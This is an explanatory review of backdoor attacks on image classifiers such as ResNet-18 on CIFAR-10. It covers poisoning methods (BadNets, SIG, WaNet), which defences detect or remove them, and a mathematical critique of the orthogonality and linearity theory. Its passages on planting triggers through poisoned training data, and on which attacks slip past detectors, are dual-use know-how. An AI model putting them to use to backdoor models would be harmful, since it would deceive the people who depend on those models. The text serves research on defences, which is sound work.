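# Orthogonality and linearity scores of backdoors in image classifiers, and how well they predict detection and removal

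## Backdoor attacks, and the defences whose results need explaining

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour, called a backdoor or "trojan", in a machine-learning model. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures about as accurately as a clean model. But when a picture contains a certain pattern, the trigger, the classifier outputs a label that the attacker chose beforehand, whatever else the picture shows. The first such attacks on deep networks date from 2017, and defences soon followed. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences. A defence that removes one backdoor may leave another almost intact, and researchers developed two scores, orthogonality and linearity, to try to explain why.

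Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people often pay a third party to do it or download a finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how a dishonest trainer could exploit this. The user sends off a network design, gets back a set of weights, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on held-back images. The trainer therefore has to keep accuracy on ordinary images high while making the model go wrong on images with the trigger. In the paper's street-sign demonstration, the trigger was an object such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which made the network read the sign as a speed limit. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. After Gu and colleagues retrained the American classifier for Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

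### How poisoning plants a backdoor

An example attack uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, deer, dog and so on), with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network is ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. The attacker picks a target label, such as "airplane", and a trigger, such as a small square sticker. He pastes the sticker onto 500 training images, 1% of the total, and changes their labels to "airplane". He then returns them to the training set and trains the network in the usual way.

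Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. The 500 altered images show frogs, trucks and cats, but all are labelled "airplane" and the sticker is the only feature they share. Weights that respond to the sticker therefore reduce the loss on all 500. The attacker adds no code or layers, and the network learns to recognise the trigger within the same weights it uses to recognise deer.

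Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a model labels correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target label. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) reports a clean accuracy of 93.87% and an ASR of 100% for a patch trigger with 1% of the training set poisoned. The model trained without poison reached a clean accuracy of 93.76%, so a user who checks only accuracy cannot tell the two models apart.

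CIFAR-10 is a very common test, but an easy one by present standards. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defence papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about a fifth used the far harder ImageNet-1K. Most of the evidence about the two scores also comes from CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training procedure, may poison the data or manipulate the model's internals, and then hands over the finished model. They exclude backdoors built into the network's architecture and attacks that flip bits in memory while the model is running. Some of the attacks they study require less control. According to *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which sorts attacks by what the attacker must control, BadNets, Blend and SIG need only a few altered images in the training set, whereas TrojanNN, Input-aware, WaNet and Lira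 require control of the training itself.

### The attacks, by kind of trigger

The 2024 study covers 14 attacks, which fall into families according to what the trigger does to the picture.

- Patch attacks cover a small area. BadNets uses one fixed patch; TrojanNN computes a patch that strongly excites chosen neurons and then retrains the model on it; Dynamic varies the patch's pattern and position; the clean-label attack (CL) puts patches only on images that already belong to the target class; Input-aware generates a different trigger for each image.
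- Blend attacks mix something faint into the whole picture. Reflection adds what looks like a reflection in glass, Blend overlays a fixed second image, and SIG adds a regular pattern of stripes.
- Filter attacks change the picture's style. Instagram applies a photo filter such as Gotham, and DFST uses a generative network to restyle the image.
- Invisible attacks make changes that people hardly notice. WaNet warps the image slightly; Invisible adds noise that an encoder network computes for each image; Lira trains its noise generator together with the classifier.
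- Composite brings in no foreign pattern at all. Its trigger is a mix of ordinary features, such as two familiar kinds of object appearing together.

SIG behaves oddly under the defences, so its design matters here. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, designed it to survive human inspection of the training data. A person can spot a frog labelled "airplane" even if the trigger is invisible, so they left all labels unchanged and added a faint signal to some images of the target class only. For traffic signs, the signal was a horizontal sine wave that changes a pixel in column $j$ of an image $m$ columns wide by $\Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$, where $\Delta$ sets the strength and $f$ is the number of waves across the image. At test time, the attacker adds the same wave, or a stronger one, to an image of any other class.

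The network has less need to learn this trigger, since it can recognise a speed-limit sign from the sign itself. Barni and colleagues therefore had to alter a large share of the target class. In their digit experiments, with 7 as the target and the same signal strength in training and testing, ASR was 28% when they altered a fifth of the 7s and 70% when they altered two fifths. Altering too many images can make the network depend on the signal and stop recognising the class without it. According to Abad and colleagues, defence papers rarely test against attacks that keep the labels correct.

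### How the defences work, and how to read their results

Model detection asks whether a finished model contains a backdoor. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built on a simple observation. In a clean model, turning every frog, truck and cat into an "airplane" takes a large change to the pictures. In a model with a sticker backdoor, the sticker will do. If $\delta_t$ is the smallest change that sends all inputs to the target label $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the real trigger, then

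$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i .$$

The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images. For each label, an optimisation procedure called trigger inversion searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to all the images. An outlier test then compares the patch sizes. If the median size is 64, the typical spread around it is 13, and one label needs a patch of only 16, the anomaly index is (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7. Zhang and colleagues flag a model when the index is above 2.0. They use the same threshold for Pixel, a later method that does the same job but optimises the pixel changes differently.

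Neural Cleanse's main weakness is that it assumes triggers are small. *ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 models with patches of different sizes. It detected every backdoor whose patch covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with 6% patches, and none with larger patches. Its search can also return the wrong pattern. For a model whose target class was "airplane", it sometimes produced something like a wing.

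Their own method, ABS, raises the activation of one neuron at a time and records how the outputs change. A neuron that raises the output for a single label regardless of the input is suspect, though a neuron for a strong natural feature can do the same. ABS therefore tries to construct a trigger that works through the suspect neuron and measures how often that trigger diverts other images to the label. This success rate is the index, and the 2024 study uses a threshold of 0.88. ABS assumes that the trigger works on images of any class and that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the output for the target label.

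Removal defences try to eliminate the backdoor from a suspect model, usually with a small set of clean images. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that contribute little on clean images, on the theory that these carry the backdoor, and then trains the model a little further. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from Wu and Wang's *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, prunes neurons whose behaviour changes sharply under small, deliberately harmful changes to the network. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains a copy of the model on clean images to serve as a "teacher", then trains the suspect model to attend to the same parts of an image as the teacher. Selective amnesia (SEAM) retrains the model on randomly labelled images until it forgets what it learned, then restores the clean task with correct labels.

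Removal is judged by both the remaining ASR and the clean accuracy, since a defender could always remove a backdoor by ruining the model. Zhang and colleagues set no cut-off for success. This matters little when the remaining ASR is 1% or 96%, but cases such as the clean-label attack, which has an ASR of 18% after ANP, are open to judgement.

In this study, input detection means looking for poisoned images in the training set. All four methods run the images through the trained network and look for those whose internal activations differ from those of other images with the same label. Activation Clustering splits each label's images into two groups and checks whether one of them looks poisoned. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and discards the images that lie furthest along it. SPECTRE does much the same, but first estimates the normal spread of the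 activations with a method that a few poisoned images cannot distort. SCAn tests statistically whether two populations describe a label's images better than one. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that a method finds, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it discards.

These input detection methods need the poisoned training set, or something like it. In the 2024 threat model, the attacker supplies a finished model, and a user who has only downloaded that model does not have the data. Success at input detection therefore helps people who train on data from the internet, but is of little use to customers of a dishonest trainer.

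In weight analysis, the defender trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their weights. Applying this classifier to a model requires no images. For each of three attacks, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 poisoned and 30 clean networks, fitted such a classifier, and tested it only on networks left out of its training. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This test is rather generous because the defender already has 30 examples of the attack.

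### Gradients, angles, R² and rank correlation

The two scores, and any check on them, rest on a little mathematics.

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network. Each number gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A network has one gradient for its loss on clean images and another for its loss on triggered images. Each gradient is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight.

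The cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and the arccosine function turns it back into an angle. If two gradients are at right angles, a sufficiently small training step on one task leaves the loss on the other almost unchanged.

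R² measures how well a straight line fits data. It is 1 when the line accounts for all the variation in the outcome, and 0 when the line predicts the outcome no better than its average does.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. For example, we can rank the attacks by orthogonality and again by the ASR that remains after Fine-pruning. A correlation of +1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean there is no consistent relation. Because rank correlation uses only positions, it suits comparisons between quantities in different units, such as degrees and percentages.

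### BadNets and SIG under the same defences

The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for two attacks, with a clean model for comparison. Both attacks had an ASR above 99% before any defence.

| Defence | Result | Clean model | BadNets | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | index, flag above 2.0 | 1.53 | 7.77 | 0.97 |
| Pixel | index, flag above 2.0 | 1.41 | 5.72 | 1.45 |
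| ABS | index, flag above 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Fine-pruning | ASR left | – | 1.5% | 79.1% |
| NAD | ASR left | – | 0.9% | 96.5% |
| ANP | ASR left | – | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| SEAM | ASR left | – | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Activation Clustering | true / false positives | – / 2.5% | 100% / 2.3% | 100% / 1.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | true / false positives | – / 6.5% | 100% / 6.5% | 80% / 6.6% |
| SPECTRE | true / false positives | – / 6.5% | 100% / 6.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
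| SCAn | true / false positives | – / 2.2% | 100% / 3.5% | 100% / 0.0% |

Every defence works against BadNets. SIG escapes all three model detectors, which give the SIG model indices close to those of the clean model. All four input detectors catch SIG, and three of them flag every poisoned image. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the other types of defence succeed against SIG, but their removal results are mixed. ANP and SEAM remove the backdoor almost completely, while Fine-pruning and NAD leave it mostly working.

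The trigger's appearance is not enough to explain these results. SIG's trigger covers the whole image, which should make it hard to find by searching for small patches, but Blend's trigger does too, and Neural Cleanse gives Blend an anomaly index of 5.67. Correct labels do not explain the results either, since all three model detectors flag the clean-label patch attack. The type of defence also fails to explain them, since Fine-pruning and ANP both delete neurons but have results of 79% and 1%.

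Zhang and colleagues proposed that two properties of the poisoned model, orthogonality and linearity, explain the defences' results. Orthogonality is the angle between the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task, and linearity is how closely a straight-line fit describes the part of the network that carries the backdoor. They argued that existing defences work well against attacks that score high on both and are especially likely to fail when either score is low.

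## Orthogonality: why training on clean images leaves a backdoor in place

A neural network that learns one task and then trains only on another usually gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Backdoors seem to resist it. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 10 epochs (passes through the training set) on data that included BadNets images, then for 100 epochs on clean images alone. The ASR was still 100% at the end.

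Under the proposed explanation, called orthogonality, the network learns the backdoor first, and later training on clean images moves the weights in directions that barely affect the output on triggered images. The mathematics comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another.

### Does the network learn the backdoor first?

In an ordinary attack, the clean and poisoned images are in the same training set, so the network need not learn one task before the other. Zhang and colleagues assume that it still learns the backdoor first, within a few epochs, and then learns the clean task gradually. At epoch 10, their BadNets model had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 71%, which rose to 94% by epoch 100. Across 13 attacks, the ASR at epoch 10 ranged from 93% to 100%.

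Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) had found much the same in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and on poisoned images. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. The slower three were SIG and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. The network learned the poisoned images faster when the poisoning rate was higher. Li and colleagues attribute the fast learning to the explicit link the attacker adds between trigger and label, which they say is far easier to learn than ten kinds of object. *DLP* (2024) also reports higher training accuracy on poisoned images early in training, for one attack that changes labels and one that doesn't.

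Some defences rely on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Li and colleagues set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss early in training, treat them as poisoned, and later train the network to unlearn them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes several later defences that refine this idea. However, Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on the clean images early in training, and point out that it covered only simple BadNets attacks.

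The network learns the backdoor and the clean task at the same time, though it finishes learning the backdoor sooner. Guessing gives a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, so a model at 71% has already made nearly three quarters of its eventual gain. The WaNet model was at 82% by epoch 10 and finished at 92%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues put the end of the first stage at epoch 5, when clean accuracy was 87%, compared with 96% at the end of training.

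Mixed training has another drawback as evidence. The poisoned images stay in the training set throughout, so a backdoor that is present at epoch 100 has had reinforcement in every epoch. Its survival needs no special explanation. The informative experiment is the one in which the poison goes away, and Zhang and colleagues ran it for BadNets:

| Training | Point measured | Clean accuracy | ASR | Linearity | Orthogonality |
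|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images present throughout | after first stage | 71% | 100% | 0.99 | 72.37° |
| Poisoned images present throughout | at the end | 94% | 100% | 0.99 | 78.79° |
| Clean images only in second stage | after first stage | 73% | 100% | 0.92 | 70.72° |
| Clean images only in second stage | at the end | 91% | 100% | 0.94 | 72.55° |

They conclude that the two kinds of training are approximately equivalent, but the final scores differ by about 6° in orthogonality and 0.05 in linearity. Some of that difference may be chance, because the linearity scores already differ by 0.07 in the first stage, which appears to be the same procedure in both cases.

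The backdoor lost no ASR over 100 epochs without a poisoned image, which is still impressive, but this is one attack on one network and one data set. The first stage must also have included many clean images, since the model had 73% accuracy at the end of it. The second stage therefore continued a task that the network had partly learned, which is a milder test than the usual continual-learning one, where the second task is new.

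*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests whether an attacker can make the network learn the backdoor slowly. The paper's defence adds a "shortcut branch" to the network, meant to absorb poisoned samples early in training. To attack it, the researchers optimised triggers to be hard for that branch to learn. This worked in the attacker's own training run, with an ASR of 99.84% in the main branch and 55.59% in the shortcut branch. But when the defender trained on the same images, the shortcut branch still absorbed the poisoned ones early. Slow poisoning may therefore be difficult for someone who only supplies data. A dishonest trainer can avoid this difficulty by adding the backdoor to a network that already classifies well, as TrojanNN does. The network then learns the backdoor after the clean task, so the argument about persistence applies only if the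 user trains the model further on clean images.

The two-stage picture is most likely to fail for label-specific poisoning, where the trigger works on one class only. For example, the network classifies a frog with the sticker as an "airplane" but still classifies a cat with the sticker as a cat. It has to recognise frogs before it can do this, so it can hardly learn the backdoor much earlier than the clean task. Zhang and colleagues trained nine such models, with final ASRs of 89% to 96% and angles around 50°, but they give no figures for epoch 10, so the two-stage picture remains untested for this kind of poisoning.

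A backdoor learned early is not always orthogonal either. The Composite attack, whose trigger consists of ordinary features, had an ASR of 93% by epoch 10, but its angle was only 40°.

### One training step on clean images

Suppose that the backdoor is in place and the network now takes a single step on clean images. Write $\theta$ for the list of all its weights, $L_b$ for the loss on triggered images and $L_c$ for the loss on clean ones. The step is

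$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_c(\theta),$$

where $\nabla L_c$ is the gradient of the clean loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, give an exact formula for what such a step does to the loss on an earlier task. With the backdoor as the earlier task, it reads

$$L_b(\theta') - L_b(\theta) = -\eta\;\nabla L_b(\tilde\theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta),$$

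where $\tilde\theta$ is some point on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. This follows from the mean value theorem in calculus, and the right-hand side is zero when the two gradients are at right angles.

When the trigger is a sticker, we can expect the gradients on clean and triggered images to be nearly at right angles. If a neuron fires only when the sticker is present, it outputs zero on a clean image. Changing the weight that carries its signal to the "airplane" output then has no effect, so that weight's entry in the clean gradient is zero. On triggered images, the same weight strongly affects the output. If the backdoor lives mostly in weights like this, the two gradients have their large entries in different places and their dot product is small. This argument doesn't apply to a trigger made of ordinary features, because the neurons that respond to those features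 also fire on clean images.

Mirzadeh and colleagues studied how forgetting depends on network width, the number of neurons or channels per layer. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to read digits at five successive rotations, from 0° to 90°. With 32 neurons per layer, accuracy on the first rotation had fallen by 62 percentage points after the fifth. With 2,048, it had fallen by 48. In a second experiment, a WideResNet (a residual network with adjustable width) learned 20 groups of five classes from CIFAR-100. Making it eight times wider reduced the drop in accuracy on the first group from 42 points to 31. They also plotted the angle between the gradient at the end of the first task and the gradients at the end of later ones, and this angle stayed closer to 90° in wider networks. Adding layers did not help, and sometimes made forgetting worse.

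This fits the idea that orthogonal gradients protect old tasks, but it is a weak test of that idea. The formula applies to two gradients taken at almost the same weights, while the plot compares gradients taken at the ends of different tasks, between which the weights have moved a long way. Wider networks also had sparser gradients, and their weights moved less during training. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer both as further explanations.

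Zhang and colleagues use the width result to explain their own finding that the final angle for BadNets rose from about 60° in a network with four convolutional layers to 76° in one with eight. But they varied the number of layers, and adding layers did not reduce forgetting in the earlier experiments.

The one-step formula also has limits in explaining why a backdoor persists. A hundred epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 39,000 steps at a typical batch size of 128, and small effects can add up. In addition, a small step on clean images weakens the backdoor only if the angle is above 90°, because an angle below 90° makes the dot product positive and the step then lowers the backdoor loss. All the angles that Zhang and colleagues report for backdoored models are below 90°, so by this formula a tiny clean step would have strengthened every one of those backdoors.

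A network that has fully learned the backdoor is near the minimum of $L_b$, where the gradient of the loss is close to zero whatever its direction. The network's outputs can still change sharply with the weights there, so they are better for tracking the backdoor through long training on clean images.

### From one step to a whole training run

The 2024 theory does track outputs. For simplicity it treats the network as having a single output $f(x;\theta)$, which one can think of as the "airplane" score for image $x$, and it uses squared error as the loss. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights when the backdoor stage ends and $\theta_c$ the weights when the clean stage ends. Write

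$$\phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_b)$$

for the gradient of the score itself, rather than of the loss. As long as the weights stay close to $\theta_b$,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_b) + \phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_b).$$

The new score is the old score plus the sum of the effects of each weight's movement. In this approximation, the images affect training only through the dot products $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ between pairs of them. These products form the neural tangent kernel, which gives the theory its name. The approximation is linear in the weights, whereas the linearity score concerns how part of the network responds to changes in its input.

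Now assume that for every triggered image $x_b$ the total movement of the weights during clean training is at right angles to $\phi(x_b)$:

$$\phi(x_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b)=0 .$$

Put $\theta_c$ into the approximation and the second term vanishes, which leaves

$$f(x_b;\theta_c) = f(x_b;\theta_b).$$

This is Theorem 3.4 of Zhang and colleagues. Clean training leaves the output on triggered images exactly as it was, so the backdoor stays.

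The proof takes one line because its assumption, that the weights move at right angles to $\phi(x_b)$, is equivalent within a linear approximation to its conclusion, that the output on $x_b$ does not change. Whether the weights of a real network move this way needs evidence. The orthogonality score does not measure this directly, since it compares two average loss gradients.

### When the gradients overlap

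No attack in the study reaches 90°, so the results that allow for some overlap are more useful. The first describes where clean training ends up.

For each clean image $x_i$ with correct output $y_i$, let $\tilde y_i = y_i - f(x_i;\theta_b)$ be the error that remains when the clean stage starts. This is the residual, and $\tilde Y_c$ is the list of residuals for all $n_c$ clean images. Put the vectors $\phi(x_i)$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Phi_c$, with one row per weight and one column per clean image. $\Phi_b$ is the same for the $n_b$ triggered images. Clean training looks for a movement $d=\theta_c-\theta_b$ that removes every residual, which in the linear approximation means

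$$\Phi_c^{T} d = \tilde Y_c .$$

The same movement changes the score on a triggered image by $\Delta(x_b)=\phi(x_b)\cdot d$. That change is the whole danger to the backdoor.

Let $r_b$ be the mean squared error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, before clean training, and $\tilde r_b$ the same error afterwards. Because $(a+b)^2$ is never more than $2a^2+2b^2$,

$$\tilde r_b \;\le\; 2r_b + 2\,\overline{\Delta(x_b)^2},$$

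where the bar means an average over triggered images. This is Theorem 3.6. The first term is small if the network learned the backdoor well, so everything turns on the second, and Lemma 3.7 bounds it:

$$\overline{\Delta(x_b)^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n_b}\,\bigl\lVert (\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_c)^{-1}\bigr\rVert_{op}^2\;\lVert \tilde Y_c\rVert^2\;\bigl\lVert \Phi_c^{T}\Phi_b\bigr\rVert_F^2 .$$

The last factor is the overlap between clean and triggered gradients. The matrix $\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_b$ holds the dot product of every clean gradient with every triggered one, and its Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is zero if every pair is at right angles. $\lVert \tilde Y_c\rVert$ is the length of the vector of residuals, which measures how much clean training still has to correct. The operator norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{op}$ is the most a matrix can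 stretch a vector. Here it is large when some clean images have almost the same gradient but need different corrections, because the weights must move far to separate them.

For example, suppose a network with three weights gives an "airplane" score of 1 to both a frog with the sticker and an ordinary frog when the backdoor stage ends. The attacker wants the first score. Clean training has to lower the second to 0, so the ordinary frog's residual is −1. If the ordinary frog's gradient is $(2,0,0)$, changing the first weight by −0.5 lowers its score to 0, because 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The weight change is therefore $d=(-0.5,0,0)$.

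If the triggered frog has the gradient $(0,1,0)$, its score depends only on the second weight, which did not change, so the score stays at 1. Theorem 3.4 covers this case.

If its gradient is $(0.6,0.8,0)$, the angle between the two gradients is 53° and their dot product is 1.2. The score on the triggered frog changes by 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 and falls to 0.7, a squared error of 0.09. In the lemma, $\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_c$ is 4, so the bound is $(1/4)^2 \times 1 \times 1.2^2 = 0.09$, which equals the actual error. The theorem then allows an error of up to 0.18.

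If the ordinary frog's gradient is shortened to $(1,0,0)$ and nothing else changes, the angle is still 53°. But the first weight must now move by −1 to correct the ordinary frog, and the score on the triggered frog drops by 0.6, to 0.4, which is twice the previous drop. How much of a backdoor survives therefore depends on the gradients' lengths and the residuals' size as well as the angle. Zhang and colleagues treat those other factors as constants, which is fair within one model but doubtful when ranking different attacks by angle alone. They also write that the residual is zero when the tasks are orthogonal, but in the first case above the gradients are at right angles and the residual is −1.

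Zhang and colleagues make a more serious mistake when they infer that clean training will weaken the backdoor if the overlap is large. The lemma gives only an upper limit on the damage, and a high limit does not mean that any damage occurs. Suppose that the clean picture were an airplane whose score had to rise from 0 to 1, with the gradient $(2,0,0)$ as before. With the same 53° overlap, the triggered frog's score would rise from 1 to 1.3. That gives a squared-error loss of 0.09, even though the network is now more likely to call the frog an airplane. The theory supports only the conclusion that the backdoor survives when the overlap is small.

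Even in that direction, nobody has shown that the bound is tight enough to be useful. The overlap is a sum over every pair of clean and triggered images, and with 50,000 training images it could easily be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate the overlap for any of their models.

### A matrix with no inverse

The published proof contains a mistake, although a repairable one. It gives the movement of the weights as

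$$d = (\Phi_c\Phi_c^{T})^{-1}\Phi_c\tilde Y_c .$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every weight. It is a sum of $n_c$ simple pieces, one per clean image, and it cannot have an inverse if there are fewer images than weights. In the example it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the formula is undefined for the network in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that $\Phi_c$ has full row rank, which requires at least as many images as weights. For the lemma they go further and assume that $\Phi_c$ is itself invertible, which requires exactly as many. Yet the linear approximation is supposed to hold for overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the data. The assumptions contradict each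 other.

With more weights than images, many movements remove all the residuals. In the example the second and third weights could do anything at all, since the ordinary frog's score does not depend on them. Gradient descent still picks out one solution. Each of its steps is a combination of the clean images' gradients, so the total movement is too, and $d=\Phi_c a$ for some list of numbers $a$. Substituting this into $\Phi_c^{T}d=\tilde Y_c$ gives $\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_c\,a=\tilde Y_c$, and therefore

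$$d = \Phi_c(\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_c)^{-1}\tilde Y_c .$$

This is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest movement that fits all the clean images. The matrix to invert now has one row and one column per *image*, and it has an inverse whenever no clean image's gradient is a combination of the others. The changes on all the triggered images together are

$$\Phi_b^{T}d = \Phi_b^{T}\Phi_c\,(\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_c)^{-1}\tilde Y_c ,$$

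and the length of this list is at most $\lVert\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_b\rVert_F \cdot \lVert(\Phi_c^{T}\Phi_c)^{-1}\rVert_{op}\cdot\lVert\tilde Y_c\rVert$. Squaring that and dividing by $n_b$ gives the bound in Lemma 3.7, term for term.

The result still holds, and the corrected argument is slightly better than the original because it starts from a simpler condition. Theorem 3.4 had to assume that the weights move at right angles to the triggered images' gradients. The corrected argument derives this from the clean and triggered gradients being at right angles to each other.

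How well the repair works depends on the training method. Weight decay, a common setting, also pulls every weight towards zero. In the example, it would shrink the second weight, and with it the score on the triggered frog, even though the gradients are perpendicular.

### Do real networks stay close to the linear approximation?

All of this holds only while the weights stay near $\theta_b$. In theory, an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights can learn a task while its weights hardly move, so the approximation holds throughout training. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested whether networks of practical size behave this way and mostly found that they do not.

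One of their tests measured how much the gradients $\phi(x)$ change when the weights move a certain distance. In a linear model they would not change at all, and the theory they were testing allows a value of up to 0.5. For a ten-layer WideResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the value was many orders of magnitude higher at every width they could run, and it increased with more images. Even a two-layer network with 16 data points exceeded this limit at widths of up to ten million.

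The 0.5 limit comes from a guarantee about one fast optimisation method, so failing to meet it does not rule out the linear approximation for other purposes. The test also started from random weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues expand around a model that has already trained for 10 epochs. In the same test, the WideResNet's gradients on different images were linearly independent even at small widths, which supports the repaired proof because its matrix inverse requires this independence.

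Wenger and colleagues repeated the experiments on width and forgetting. In a shallow network, they confirmed Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that as width increases, the weights move less and the network forgets less. WideResNets gave the same result when trained for only a few epochs per task (Mirzadeh and colleagues used five), but largely because they had not learned each task well and so had less to forget. When the WideResNets were trained to convergence, width no longer reduced forgetting, and the weights moved a long way even in networks wider than those used in practice.

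The clean stage in the backdoor experiment lasted 100 epochs, and ResNet-18 is not especially wide, so the experiment was much closer to the conditions in which the approximation broke down. Zhang and colleagues could have checked the approximation by comparing the scores predicted by the linear formula with the network's final scores, but they don't report that comparison or how far the weights moved. The BadNets backdoor did survive clean training, but the explanation is uncertain. A looser version of it, that training on clean images does little to change the weights that respond to a sticker, may be true even where the theorems do not apply.

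### What the theorems say about defences

The theorems cover the case where someone takes a backdoored model and continues ordinary training on clean images. They don't cover most defences, which delete neurons, train on random labels or leave the weights unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues give a separate, informal argument linking orthogonality to defences. They reason that if the backdoor and the clean task use different neurons, a defender can more easily find the backdoor's neurons and remove them without harming the rest. This is plausible and fits the picture of a neuron that detects a sticker, but it is a hypothesis about pruning and unlearning that doesn't follow from the theorems. It is also in some tension with them, because the theorems imply that a highly orthogonal backdoor is the most likely to survive further training, while the hypothesis implies that it is the easiest to remove.

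## Linearity: the backdoor as a flat region of the input space

The second score, linearity, began with an observation about images that contain the same sticker. The sticker sets certain pixels to fixed values, so if we treat images as points in space, these images lie on a flat surface. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) turned this into a theorem about backdoors and a defence called NONE. Zhang and colleagues later adapted the idea in a study that shares one author with the earlier paper.

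### A picture with three pixels

Suppose a picture has only three pixels, with brightness values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 1. Each picture is a point in a cube. The attacker's trigger sets the third pixel to 0.9, which changes (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.9). The first two pixels can still take any value, so the triggered pictures fill the flat slice of the cube where $x_3 = 0.9$.

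The same reasoning works for an image of any size. Let the mask $m$ be a list with a 1 for each pixel value that the trigger covers and a 0 for each one it leaves alone, and let $t$ hold the trigger's own values. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Now put the mask on the diagonal of a matrix $A$, with zeros elsewhere, and let $b = At$. Every triggered image then satisfies

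$$A\tilde x = b .$$

In the example, $A$ keeps only the third pixel, so the equation reduces to $x_3 = 0.9$. Conversely, any picture that satisfies the equation already contains the trigger.

### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 3.3 concerns an ideal backdoor, which is both complete and precise. A backdoor is "complete" if every triggered image gets the target label (an ASR of 100%). It is "precise" if no other combination of mask and pattern can move an image from another class to the target label. According to the theorem, a backdoor meets both conditions exactly when the flat set $\{x : Ax = b\}$ is its only region of the input space.

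The proof first shows that the set of triggered images is identical to the flat set, as in the three-pixel example. The rest follows from the two definitions. The proof doesn't depend on layers, weights or training, so the theorem would also apply to a lookup table that paired every possible image with a label. The theorem describes where triggered images are, but not how a network processes them.

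The two conditions also contradict each other if read literally. If setting the third pixel to 0.9 always produces "airplane", then so does setting the third pixel to 0.9 and the second to 0.5. The second trigger uses a different mask, so the backdoor is not precise. A "trigger" that covers the whole picture with a photograph of a real airplane would also violate the precision condition.

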